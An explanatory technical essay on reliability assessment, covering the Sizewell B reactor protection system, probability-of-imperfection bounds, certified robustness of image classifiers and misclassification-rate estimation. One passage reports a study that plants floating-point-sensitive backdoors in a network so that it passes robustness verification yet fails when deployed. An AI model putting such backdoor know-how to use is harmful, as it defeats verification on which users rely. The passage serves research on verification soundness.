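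By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once per billion hours takes about 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for a single copy. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers running ten copies at once would wait about 114,000 years on average for the first failure. The same arithmetic limits what test mileage can show about automated cars.

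Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by modelling an observer's beliefs about the failure rate. An observer who starts with no knowledge of the rate and sees t hours without a failure should give even odds that the next t hours will also be failure-free. The observer would therefore need to see a billion failure-free hours before giving even odds of another billion.

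Finding and fixing bugs does not remove the limit, because the remaining faults cause failures less and less often. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examine, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times the estimate. Their 2011 paper notes that cheap computers now make it possible to simulate far more tests, but doubts about the test equipment and the oracle then limit the reliability that can be claimed.

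### Possible perfection and the pA × pB bound

Littlewood proposed that, because the second channel is simple, an assessor could estimate the probability that it has any fault at all, rather than how often it fails. *The use of proof in diversity arguments* applies this idea to a system like Sizewell's, where the second channel might be simple enough to be claimed perfect. A *perfect* program never fails, however long it runs, so it must do more than meet its specification.

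The *probability of imperfection* is an assessor's probability that a program contains any fault that could ever make it fail. To interpret it as a frequency, Littlewood and Rushby use the share of imperfect programs among all those that comparable teams and methods might have produced for the same task.

The derivation starts from the assumption that the assessor knows pA, the probability that the complex channel A fails on a randomly selected demand, and pB, the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect.

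1. A either fails or works on the demand, and B is either perfect or imperfect, which gives four cases. The system cannot fail if A works or if B is perfect, so only one case contributes:

   P(system fails) = P(system fails, given that A fails and B is imperfect) × P(A fails and B is imperfect).

2. The conservative assumption is that an imperfect B fails on every demand on which A fails. The first factor then becomes 1:

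   P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect).

3. The rule for conditional probability splits the right-hand side into P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × pB.

4. B's imperfection is a fixed property of the program and does not change from one demand to the next. If the assessor already knows pA, learning that B is imperfect provides no information about whether A will fail on this particular demand. The first factor in step 3 is therefore pA, and

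   P(system fails) ≤ pA × pB.

The assumption in step 2 is very pessimistic, since many faults affect only a few demands. But because it assumes that an imperfect B fails on every demand on which A fails, the bound holds even if some demands are hard for both A and B.

### When the two values are uncertain

Nobody knows pA and pB exactly, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be linked. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that the project went well, in which case both values are 1 in 10,000, and a 10% chance that it went badly, in which case both are 1 in 100. The average of each value is about 1.1 in 1,000, and multiplying the averages gives about 1.2 in a million. The correct bound is the average of the products, which is about 10 in a million. Finding B imperfect would suggest that the project went badly, which would raise the assessor's estimate of pA.

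Littlewood and Rushby argue that such links arise mainly from causes common to both channels, such as a misunderstanding of what the system must do. They collect these in a third number, C, and assume that both channels are certain to fail if a common cause is present. If C absorbs all the dependence, the bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × PA × PB,

where PA and PB are the assessor's average estimates of pA and pB, assuming no common cause.

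With C at 1 in 100,000 and the other two at 1 in 1,000 each, the result is about 1.1 in 100,000, and common causes account for ten-elevenths of it. The value of C comes from a recommended UK nuclear industry limit on how low a probability assessors may claim for common-cause faults. With that value, improving either channel could not bring the result down to the 1 in 10 million required at Sizewell. Using different technology in the two channels removes some common causes. The secondary system used established British technology alongside a digital system from the American company Westinghouse (Hansard, 1991). Both channels could still fail if they shared an error about how the reactor behaves.

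For a formally verified channel B, Littlewood and Rushby consider a probability of imperfection of 1 in 1,000 plausible. They attribute most of this to errors in the formal specification and to gaps between the proof and the running system, where testers of verified software have since found most of the bugs. They allow about 1 in 10,000 for the possibility that the proof tool accepted an invalid proof. In *What Does V&V Actually Achieve?*, a set of slides on the same work, Rushby justifies a small allowance partly by observing that nobody had exploited a flaw in a verification tool to prove a false theorem. That is no longer true after the false proofs in Lean in 2026.

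### The same idea for a single program

For a single program, the calculation is shorter. A perfect program contributes no failures, so

P(failure) = P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect).

If an assessor gives a program a 1 in 100 probability of being imperfect, and expects it to fail on 1 demand in 1,000 if it is, the probability of failure on the next demand is 1 in 100,000. An assessor who doesn't know how often an imperfect program would fail can assume it fails on every demand, which makes the probability of failure at most the probability of imperfection. In conventional reliability testing, the assessor instead assumes the program is imperfect and estimates how often it fails.

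Over a long life, a program with this probability of failure is very different from one that is known to fail on 1 demand in 100,000. The possibly perfect program has a 99% chance of never failing, so its chance of getting through a million demands without a failure is at least 99%. For the other program, that chance is about 1 in 22,000.

Bertolino and Strigini compare a low failure rate with probable perfection for an airliner type that completes 3.6 million flights. Even a failure rate of 1 in 10 million flights gives only a 70% chance of never having a failure of the kind in question, while 90% confidence in perfection gives at least a 90% chance. Over the 60 demands they assume for a reactor, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is enough to give a 94% chance of no failure. At Sizewell, possible perfection was therefore appealing mainly because it offered a way to combine the two channels.

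Assessors often state an upper limit for each factor and how confident they are in it. If they are 95% confident that the probability of imperfection is below 1 in 1,000, and 95% confident that the failure rate if imperfect is also below 1 in 1,000, they can be at least 90% confident that the product is below 1 in a million. The product can exceed its limit only if at least one factor exceeds its own, and the probability of that is at most 5% + 5%, whether or not the two doubts are independent.

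Given this result, the probability that the program fails on the next demand could still be about 1 in 20, rather than 1 in a million. In the worst case, the same 5% of doubt applies to both factors, and both equal 1 within that 5%, where the program is therefore certain to fail.

### Updating after failure-free operation

Experience should change these beliefs, and Bayes' theorem describes how. Rushby and colleagues consider a program that has completed r demands without a failure and ask for the probability that it will complete n more. Let f be the assessor's initial probability that the program is fault-free, and q its failure rate if it is faulty. The answer is

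[f + (1 − f)(1 − q)^(r+n)] / [f + (1 − f)(1 − q)^r].

The assessor has a value for f but usually no good basis for beliefs about q. *Conservative Bayesian inference* therefore uses the beliefs about q that give the least favourable prediction. In the worst case here, all the probability of a faulty program falls on a single value of q, so the assessor only has to find the q that makes the formula smallest.

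Take f = 90%, with 1,000 clean demands behind the program and 1,000 ahead. If q were 1 in 10, the clean record would have practically ruled the fault out. If q were 1 in a million, the fault would be unlikely to matter in the next 1,000 demands. The worst value lies in between, at about 7.2 in 10,000. A faulty program then has a 48.7% chance of completing the first 1,000 demands and a 23.7% chance of completing all 2,000. The formula gives

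(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.237) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.487) ≈ 0.974.

The assessor can therefore predict at least a 97.4% chance of no failure in the next 1,000 demands, compared with about 50% for the observer who starts with no knowledge. Most of this confidence comes from f, which already guaranteed 90% before the program ran. If f is 50%, the same record supports only about 83%.

The prediction weakens as it covers more demands. For the next 10,000, the guaranteed chance of no failure is about 92.7%, little better than the initial 90%. Rushby and colleagues suggest that aircraft certification works this way in practice. About 1,000 test flights cannot support a prediction for the hundreds of millions of flights that an aircraft type may eventually make, but they can support one for a small fleet in its first six months. If those flights are free of failures, they are added to r when the fleet grows. In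 the example, after the program completes those 10,000 demands without failure, the guaranteed chance for another 10,000 rises to about 97.5%.

### A judgement with little data behind it

All of these results require an estimate of the probability of perfection, and there are few data on which to base one. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought it would be difficult to assign a probability of error to a proof. They also pointed out that one cannot tell from a faulty proof whether the program fails rarely or constantly. Bertolino and Strigini mention the guidance software of the Ariane 5 rocket, whose defect was certain to cause the loss of the mission. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

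A track record would have to be very long to support a small probability of imperfection. If a method has succeeded in all n of its past applications and the assessor starts with no other knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini give the probability of success in the next one as (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, an assessor would need 998 comparable programs, all perfect, to put the next program's probability of imperfection at 1 in 1,000. Even then, the assessor could know only that the programs had not failed so far, not that they were perfect.

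Some practitioners go further and reject any use of probability for design faults. According to Littlewood and Strigini, these practitioners believe that demanding such figures wastes resources and tempts people into self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone puts a number on it, and that engineers who disagree about which safety practices work best are already disagreeing about how likely accidents are. If the calculation shows only weak grounds for confidence in a system, they consider that a useful result.

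Existing standards also depend on an unstated judgement of this kind. Rushby notes that DO-178B, a set of guidelines for aircraft software, had 65 objectives for its second-highest level and 66 for its highest. Regulators associated these levels with failure rates of about 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion per hour, but the guidelines did not explain why one more objective should reduce the rate a hundredfold. Rushby thinks it is better to understand the extra work as raising the probability that the software is perfect.

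These replies justify stating the judgement openly but do not show that 1 in 1,000 is the right figure for any particular program. Weaker claims are easier to defend and still useful. Bertolino and Strigini consider more than 90% confidence in perfection plausible for a very simple, heavily checked program, such as one comparing a sensor reading with a threshold. If the probability of imperfection is 10%, the primary channel fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and C is the same as before, the bound is about 1.1 in 10,000, roughly nine times better than the primary channel alone.

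Rushby and colleagues propose two ways to get better figures. Researchers could ask certifiers how many out of 100 systems that met a given set of objectives would ever fail because of a fault of the relevant kind. They could also count how many certified systems have been in service without ever failing. Both approaches have weaknesses, but other people could at least check the numbers.

### What the Sizewell assessors used

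The assessors at Sizewell relied on more conventional evidence. Besides the 5,000 simulated demands, the primary system's code underwent a retrospective static analysis, which Ward (1993) describes in *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell ‘B’ Primary Protection System*. *The reliability of the Sizewell `B´ reactor protection system* (Daly and Orme, 1992) describes separate reliability assessments of the two systems. In both, the rates that the assessors assigned to common-mode failures, which affect redundant parts at the same time, limited the claimed reliability more than random hardware failures did.

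Combining the primary system's failure rate with a probability of imperfection for the secondary system came later. Littlewood and Rushby write only that it "might have been possible" to claim that the secondary system had no design faults. Their calculation assumes that both channels run software, whereas Sizewell's secondary system was hard-wired. They describe their example figures as comparable to those used for real systems, and present their argument as the first with which assessors could rigorously defend such figures.

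The bound would also need to be adjusted for the rare faults that only the primary system covered. If such faults caused 1 in 10,000 demands, and the primary system failed on 1 in 1,000 of those demands, they alone would add 1 failure in 10 million demands, which equals the whole allowance for the protection system.

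## Image classifiers certified against small changes

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a label such as "dog" or "stop sign" to a picture. Littlewood and Rushby's bound for Sizewell relies on a reasonable chance that one of the two channels never fails, but no assessor could claim this for a classifier, because classifiers mislabel some pictures in almost every test. Nobody can precisely specify a dog in pixel values either, so researchers prove a narrower property for one picture at a time. The usual certificate guarantees that no change to the picture smaller than a stated size alters the label the classifier gives it.

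Small changes matter because of *adversarial examples*, pictures that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gets them wrong. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, write the property as an inequality. The network gives each label a score and chooses the highest. It is *locally robust* at an image x₀ with label y if

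score of y − score of any other label > 0

for every image x in which each pixel value differs from its value in x₀ by at most ε.

Many studies use CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes. Each pixel has three colour values, so a photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. The usual values of ε are 2/255 and 8/255, which correspond to 2 or 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Even at 2/255, one photograph can have up to 5^3072 altered versions, a number with more than 2,000 digits, so a guarantee needs a proof because testing cannot cover them all.

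### Interval bound propagation

*Interval bound propagation* replaces each number in the network with a range, and carries the ranges forward from one layer to the next. A toy classifier with two pixel values and two neurons is enough to show the method:

- a = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- b = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- margin = a − b − 0.3

The margin is the score for "cat" minus the score for "dog", so the label is "cat" as long as the margin is positive. For an image with x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, a is 1.0, b is 0.2 and the margin is 0.5. The calculation for changes of up to 0.1 has three steps:

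1. x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5.
2. a therefore lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and b between 0 and 0.4.
3. The margin is at least 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1.

Since 0.1 is positive, no change of up to 0.1 can turn the cat into a dog.

For changes of up to 0.15, the same steps give a lowest margin of −0.1, so the method stops without a result. The label is still safe, because the true lowest margin is 0.2. The method combines the smallest a, which needs x₁ to be low, with the largest b, which needs x₁ to be high, but x₁ cannot be both in the same image. In this example, interval bounds certify changes of up to 0.125, half the true limit of 0.25.

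Tighter methods keep track of which inputs each neuron depends on, and *branch and bound* also divides the problem into cases. Here it is natural to split on whether neuron b is switched on. If it is, a − b equals 2x₂, so the margin is at least 2 × 0.25 − 0.3 = 0.2. If it is off, b is zero and the margin is at least 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The margin is positive in both cases, which proves the certificate for 0.15. Ren and colleagues describe how tools compute a bound for each case, close the case if the bound is positive, and otherwise split it again on another neuron.

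Each split can double the work, so most research here is about speed. On 500 problems from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures, and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Ren and colleagues cut the average verification time by 17% to 30% by skipping cases that were unlikely to be conclusive. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes evaluating CIFAR-10 classifiers on a cluster with four H100 graphics processors in each machine.

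Another approach limits how fast the scores can change as the input changes. This limit is called a Lipschitz constant. In the toy classifier, a change of size ε moves the margin by at most 2ε, so a margin of 0.5 protects the label against changes of up to 0.25. This bound is exact for the toy classifier, but the constants computed for large networks are usually overestimates. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), methods of this type perform best on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

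### Randomized smoothing

*Randomized smoothing* gives certificates without analyzing the network's internals. It makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, runs an ordinary classifier on every copy, and returns the most common label. The certificate applies to that label, not to the original classifier's output.

The noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, independently for each pixel value. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. No change smaller than

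R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)]

alters the winner. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) about −2.33. With noise of 0.5, a top-class probability of 0.99 and a runner-up at 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The formula follows from the overlap between two clouds of noisy copies. Changing the picture by a distance d shifts the cloud by d, and if d is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap. In the worst case, the cloud moves straight towards the copies that get a different label, and the top-class probability falls from Φ(2.33) to Φ(2.33 − d/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. At a distance of 1.16, the probability reaches one half and the vote is tied.

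Distance here is the square root of the sum of squared changes, so the radius is not directly comparable with 2/255 or 8/255. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by 2/255 moves it a distance of 0.43, and changing them by 8/255 moves it 1.74. A radius of 1.16 therefore covers every change of up to 2/255 per value, but not every change of up to 8/255.

The tester estimates pA from a sample and uses a lower confidence limit, because the exact value is unknown. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label and the tester accepts a 1 in 1,000 risk of error, the calculation behind the rule of three gives a lower limit of 0.9931. With noise of 0.5, the certified radius is then 1.23. With 100,000 copies that all get the same label, the radius is 1.91, so a hundred times as much computing extends it by only about half.

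The accepted risk applies to each picture separately. In a test on 10,000 pictures, up to ten certificates on average would use a limit that is too high, which could inflate the share of certified pictures by 0.1 percentage points. Certificates from interval bounds have no sampling error.

The formula also describes the winner of an unlimited vote, while a classifier in service counts a limited number of votes. Suppose someone changes the picture with a certified radius of 1.16 by 1.0, which is within the certified range. In the worst case, only about 63% of noisy copies would still get the right label. A vote among 100 copies would then fail to give that label a majority about 0.6% of the time, even though the certificate is correct.

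### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

*Certified accuracy* is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly with a proof that no small change of a stated size alters the label. It combines two of the claims from the first section: a universal claim about all the altered versions of each certified picture, and an estimate of how often such pictures occur. If a verifier certifies 6,200 of 10,000 test pictures, the 95% margin of error is about one percentage point, provided that the test pictures are a random sample of the pictures the classifier will process in deployment. If they are not, the error may be larger, and the proofs about individual pictures do not correct it.

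A classifier's *robust accuracy* is the share of inputs that it labels correctly and that no change of the stated size can turn into an error. Researchers can rarely measure it exactly, but it lies between certified accuracy, which may be too low because the verifier can fail to prove a property that holds, and accuracy under attack, which may be too high because an attack can miss a change that causes an error. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports both, using a standard collection of attacks called AutoAttack for the second. The networks were trained and tested with changes of 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and of 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST.

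In a hypothetical example, a classifier labels 9,000 of 10,000 pictures correctly, an attack succeeds on 2,400 of those 9,000, and a verifier certifies 6,200. Robust accuracy is then between 62% and 66%. The other 400 pictures are undecided, because the attack found no harmful change and the verifier could not rule one out. If accuracy under attack were lower than certified accuracy, either the attack or the verifier would contain an error.

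Certified accuracy percentages can only be interpreted alongside the dataset and the size of change. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes a faster form of smoothing, which its developers ran on two small computers. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy fell from 83.8% at a radius of 0.5 to 75.7% at a radius of 3.0 on one computer, and from 85.0% to 77.0% on the other. The radius is the sum of the changes in all pixel values. Changing every value by 2/255 would add up to about 24, eight times the largest radius tested, so these scores are not comparable with certified accuracy at 2/255.

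Neither measure is a failure rate for ordinary use. A picture counts against robust accuracy if just one of its 5^3072 versions is harmful, even if no camera would produce that version. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, argue that the proportion of harmful versions is more useful in practice, since every real application tolerates some risk. Their argument is convincing for noise and dirt on the lens, but weaker for an attacker, who will look for a harmful version, however rare, and use it every time.

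### What the certificate leaves out

A robustness certificate shows that a classifier's label is stable under small changes to the picture, but not that the label is right. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, give the extreme case of a classifier that labels everything "dog", which is perfectly robust but useless. Certified accuracy avoids this problem on a test set, where people have supplied the true labels, but in deployment nobody has labelled the incoming pictures. An operator who ran the verifier on each new picture would learn only whether the label is stable.

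The certified changes are also much smaller than those that leave a picture's meaning intact. Citing earlier work on real image datasets, Zhao and colleagues report that pictures of different classes are at least 2r apart, where r is three to seven times the size of change that robustness studies normally use. A classifier could therefore tolerate much larger changes without confusing one class with another, but the certificate does not show that it does. The certificate also does not cover changes that alter many pixels by large amounts, such as turning a road sign by a few degrees or covering part of it with snow.

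A new photograph falls within a region certified at 2/255 only if it matches a test photograph to within two brightness steps at all 3,072 values, which separately taken photographs almost never do. P(outside) in the decomposition formula is therefore close to 1, and the certificates put practically no upper limit on the error rate in use. Like ordinary test results, they are evidence about the classifier's general behaviour.

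Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, try to extend certificates to natural changes such as fog. No simple equation describes all foggy versions of a street scene, so they use a second neural network, a *generative model* that learned from data how fog alters pictures. The model takes a clear picture and a short list of numbers z, which controls the kind and amount of fog, and produces a foggy version. The team joins the generative model and the classifier into a single network. A verifier then tries to prove that the label stays correct for every z up to a stated size.

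Joining the two networks made verification harder because generative models often end in S-shaped functions, which most verifiers could not bound tightly. Wu and colleagues enclose each curve between straight lines and check the property on this simplified version. If the check finds a counterexample that does not hold for the real network, they tighten the lines around that point and repeat the check.

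One study tested classifiers against changes in brightness and fog on CIFAR-10, and in scale, brightness, contrast and blur on MNIST. Classifiers trained to account for these shifts had significantly higher certified robustness against them than other classifiers. These results measure how much a verifier could prove about shifts generated by a model, not how often certified classifiers make errors on photographs taken in real fog.

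The generative model also becomes part of the trusted base, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only as good as the model. They cite a result that, if training goes well, real shifted pictures are very likely to lie close to generated ones. But a real foggy picture that is only close to a generated one is outside the proof unless the certificate also covers a margin around each generated picture. A failed proof returns a picture, and people who look at it can often tell whether the classifier or the generative model is at fault.

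### Exact arithmetic and the deployed network

Most verifiers prove properties of a network that calculates with exact real numbers. Deployed networks use *floating-point arithmetic*, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after each step, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In the common 32-bit format, 2^24 + 1 rounds back to 2^24, so calculating 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 from left to right gives 0, while subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary with the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed together.

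Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that a guarantee can hold for a network computed in exact arithmetic but fail for the deployed network. They prove that interval bounds are valid for the deployed network if the verifier uses the same order of operations and rounding. If the deployment environment can perform the operations in any order, there is always some order and some input for which the actual output falls outside the bounds. Verifying the network in exact arithmetic would not help, because the deployed network would still round its results.

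To test real verifiers, they planted small detector neurons in an MNIST network. One detector computes the sum above, which gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. Others respond to the order of the additions. When run in the environment it was built for, a detector activates a backdoor that changes the network's predictions. Accuracy on the test digits is 98.11% with the backdoor inactive and 0.11% with it active.

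The team ran the order-sensitive networks in eight environments, which combined two software libraries, two kinds of processor and two batch sizes. They also ran ten verifier set-ups on each type of network, using the first 100 MNIST test digits. A verifier that accounted for every environment would have certified none of the digits.

| Planted detector | Where the backdoor was active | Verifier set-ups that missed it |
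|---|---|---|
| Precision | in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, as designed | 10 of 10 |
| Order1 | 5 of 8 environments | 0 of 10 |
| Order2 | 1 of 8 environments | 6 of 10 |
| Order3 | 0 of 8 environments | 10 of 10 |

With Order1, changing the batch size from 1 to 10 on the same graphics processor and library raised accuracy from 0.11% to 98.11%. Order3 adds 512 ones and one very large number, then subtracts the large number. Its backdoor activates only if the large number comes first or second in the sum, which would happen about 0.4% of the time if the 513 terms were shuffled at random. None of the eight environments used such an order, so the verifiers missed a failure that is possible but was never observed.

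These results show that a network can pass verification and then fail on almost every input, so a certificate from these tools does not always hold after deployment. They give no failure rate for ordinary networks, because Szász and colleagues designed theirs to fail. An ordinary network contains no detector, and rounding usually shifts its scores only slightly, so rounding should matter mainly for pictures whose certified margin is close to zero. To measure the failure rate, researchers would have to run ordinary certified networks in the environments people use and count the certified pictures whose label changes.

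The existence result matters more if the user doesn't trust the network's supplier. A supplier who knows the deployment environment could plant such a backdoor, and the failure rate would then depend on the supplier's intentions, just as it depended on the intentions of the people who wrote false proofs to exploit Lean's checker.

Fixing the order of operations and the precision would remove much of the problem, provided that the verifier accounts for both. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known limit. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) examines the same gap for Lipschitz certificates, using classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing pictures.

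### Building a misclassification rate from cells

Zhao and colleagues use evidence about robustness to estimate how often a classifier will be wrong in use. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells and apply the decomposition formula, multiplying each cell's share of use by the share of inputs there that the classifier gets wrong and adding up the products. A toy case has three cells:

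| Cell | Share of use | Share of errors | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.00009 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00050 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.00059 |

The rate is about 6 in 10,000. Cell C receives only 1% of the inputs but accounts for 85% of the errors.

Their main worked example comes from a challenge set by the company Siemens Mobility, in which a classifier has to label points in a square. The points could represent traffic lights, in which case labelling a red light as green is dangerous and the reverse is merely a nuisance. The method has four steps:

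1. Choose the cell size. The closest two points with different labels are 0.004013 apart, so cells with sides of 0.004 should contain only one true label each. This gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
2. Estimate each cell's share of use by spreading a smooth bump of probability around every data point and adding up the bumps.
3. Estimate each cell's share of errors by drawing random inputs within it. This requires the true label, which comes from any data points in the cell. A cell with two different labels counts as wrong throughout.
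4. Add the products, and combine the uncertainties of the estimates into an upper limit.

A cell without data has no known label, so Zhao and colleagues label it by a majority vote of the classifier's own answers there. If the classifier is wrong throughout such a cell, the method records no errors.

The assessor can use proofs in the third step. If a verifier proves that the correct label holds throughout a cell, the share of errors there is zero. If it proves this for only part of the cell, the assessor can count the rest as errors. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) describes a statistical version that takes less computation. It draws n random inputs from a region and, if all are safe, concludes with confidence 1 − R^n that at least a share R of the region is safe. For R = 99.9% and 95% confidence,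 n is about 3,000, as in the rule of three. The paper's illustration uses only two samples, which would give just 19% confidence that at least 90% of the region is safe.

Zhao and colleagues compare their estimate with the ordinary test error, and with an average in which all cells have equal weight:

| Dataset | Test error | Equal-weight average | Estimated misclassification rate |
|---|---|---|---|
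| Siemens example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Synthetic, sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Synthetic, dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

The last two columns differ because inputs fall in some cells more often than in others. In the Siemens example, the classifier makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between the two labels, where many of the data points lie, so weighting cells by how often they occur raises the rate. On MNIST, the common cells have fewer errors than the rare ones, so weighting lowers the rate by about two-thirds.

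The difference from the test error is harder to accept. Zhao and colleagues note that if the data represent actual use, as their method assumes, the test error is already a direct estimate of the misclassification rate. Yet the test error is almost four times their figure in the Siemens example, and almost ten times for the sparse data. They attribute this to the robustness of the classifiers, which handle small changes better than new points. Part of the difference may also come from the empty cells, where the method in effect checks the classifier against its own predictions. For pictures, their figure is higher than the test error, probably because the method treats all inputs within a cell as equally likely, although cameras rarely produce most of the altered pictures it counts.

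For the Siemens example, the paper gives a variance of 0.000004 and a 97.5% upper limit of 0.4899%, barely above the estimate. Its formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the estimate, which would give about 0.88%. The printed limit matches adding 1.96 times the variance itself, so either the table labels standard deviations as variances or the limit is too low. The paper gives no upper limits for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

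### Too many cells

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 dimensions, compared with the square's two. Dividing each dimension into 250 parts would create so many cells that their number would have more than 7,000 digits. Zhao and colleagues use another neural network to compress each picture into 8 numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, then estimate the shares of use in this smaller space. They still have to test for errors among full-size pictures, so they examine only the most heavily used cells. At their reported speeds, testing the cells one after another would take about 20 hours for the 170,000 MNIST cells and about 43 hours for the 23,000 CIFAR-10 cells.

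The untested cells need an assumed error rate. The safe choice is to count every input in them as wrong, but if the tested cells cover 99% of use, the overall error rate can then never be below 1%. Using the tested cells' average error rate avoids this limit but assumes that rare inputs are no harder than common ones.

Rare errors within a cell are also hard to find, because plain random sampling needs about a million draws to see a one-in-a-million error. For images, both teams sample in stages. They first find the tenth of inputs that come closest to an error, then search around these for the closest tenth, and so on. Six stages reach errors as rare as one in a million with far fewer draws.

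Dong and colleagues extend the method by testing a random sample of small regions around known pictures and averaging the results, weighted by how often they estimate each region comes up in use. They applied it to a simulated underwater vehicle that has to recognise six objects, such as a pipe and a docking cage, and to a real ground vehicle that reads traffic signs. Their uncertainty limits reflect only the sampling of regions. They assume that errors in the estimated frequencies are negligible, which is difficult to check for the underwater pictures because they compress each one from 196,608 values to eight.

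In *adversarial training*, developers train a classifier on altered pictures to make it more robust. On CIFAR-10 this raised the ordinary test error from 8.5% to 16.3% but lowered the estimated misclassification rate. On the ground vehicle, average precision in detecting signs fell from 0.98 to about 0.81, and Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss can make the system less reliable overall. Whether robustness is worth the lost accuracy therefore depends on how often altered inputs occur in use, which a robustness score does not measure.

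### Generalisation bounds and the size of the verified region

Assessors can also use a verified region without dividing the rest of the input space into cells. A *generalisation bound* limits how far a classifier's true error rate can exceed its error rate on a test sample. If the developers did not use the m test inputs in training, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ test error + √(ln(1/δ) / 2m).

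With 100 test inputs and δ = 5%, the second term is 12.2 percentage points. A classifier with a 5% test error then has a true error of at most 17.2%, with 95% confidence.

Walker and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, also take into account that the classifier makes no errors in some verified region. The improvement depends on the region's *probability mass*, the share of actual inputs that fall inside it. By their formula, the 12.2 points shrink to 11.1 if 21% of inputs fall in the region, to 10.0 at 50% and to 8.9 at 90%. The assessor can instead keep the limit at 17.2% and have more confidence in it. By their more exact calculation, a mass of 21% halves the chance that the limit is wrong, from 5% to 2.5%.

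For large regions, the elementary split from the first section gives a tighter bound than the formula. If 90% of inputs fall in a region without errors, the split shows that the true error is at most 10% without any testing, whereas the formula gives 5% + 8.9% = 13.9%. Walker and Lomuscio acknowledge that their formula is not the tightest possible, since it leaves a gap even when the region covers all inputs.

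The paper compares verification with collecting more test data. Halving the second term with more data takes four times as many test inputs, an increase of 300%, though the paper's table lists 4,300%. People often have to label test inputs, so a proof that replaced some of those inputs would be valuable.

The results are theoretical and assume that the probability mass of the verified region is known. To estimate it, Walker and Lomuscio suggest drawing a separate sample of inputs, counting how many fall in the region, and using a lower confidence limit on that share. For regions of size 2/255 around CIFAR-10 photographs, the count would almost certainly be zero, so the bound would not improve. The approach is more promising for networks with few inputs, such as those for aircraft collision avoidance, where a verifier can cover whole ranges of flight situations.

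## Aircraft collision avoidance: proved properties and simulated encounters

An airborne collision avoidance system detects nearby aircraft and, in the last minute before a possible collision, tells the pilot how to avoid it. It acts only when flight planning and air traffic control have failed to keep the aircraft apart. Its main inputs are a few distances, speeds and angles, which makes it easier to verify than an image classifier. Developers use statistical models of real traffic to estimate how often the systems fail.

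### The systems in service and the research networks

Regulators currently require large passenger aircraft to carry TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which projects each aircraft's path in a straight line and applies hand-written rules. Its successor, ACAS X, uses a table that gives a penalty for every available advisory in each situation, and it chooses the advisory with the lowest penalty. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains how developers compute the table backwards from the moment of collision. They assign a large penalty to a collision and a small one to an alert, to limit unnecessary alerts. For each earlier moment, a program calculates the average penalty of what could follow each advisory, allowing for random movements by the other aircraft and slow reactions by the pilot.

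ACAS Xa is designed to replace TCAS, which remains the mandated system. ACAS Xa has a published international standard, and manufacturers can build it under a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) order. Other versions are ACAS Xu for drones, ACAS sXu for small drones, and ACAS Xr, which will cover helicopters.

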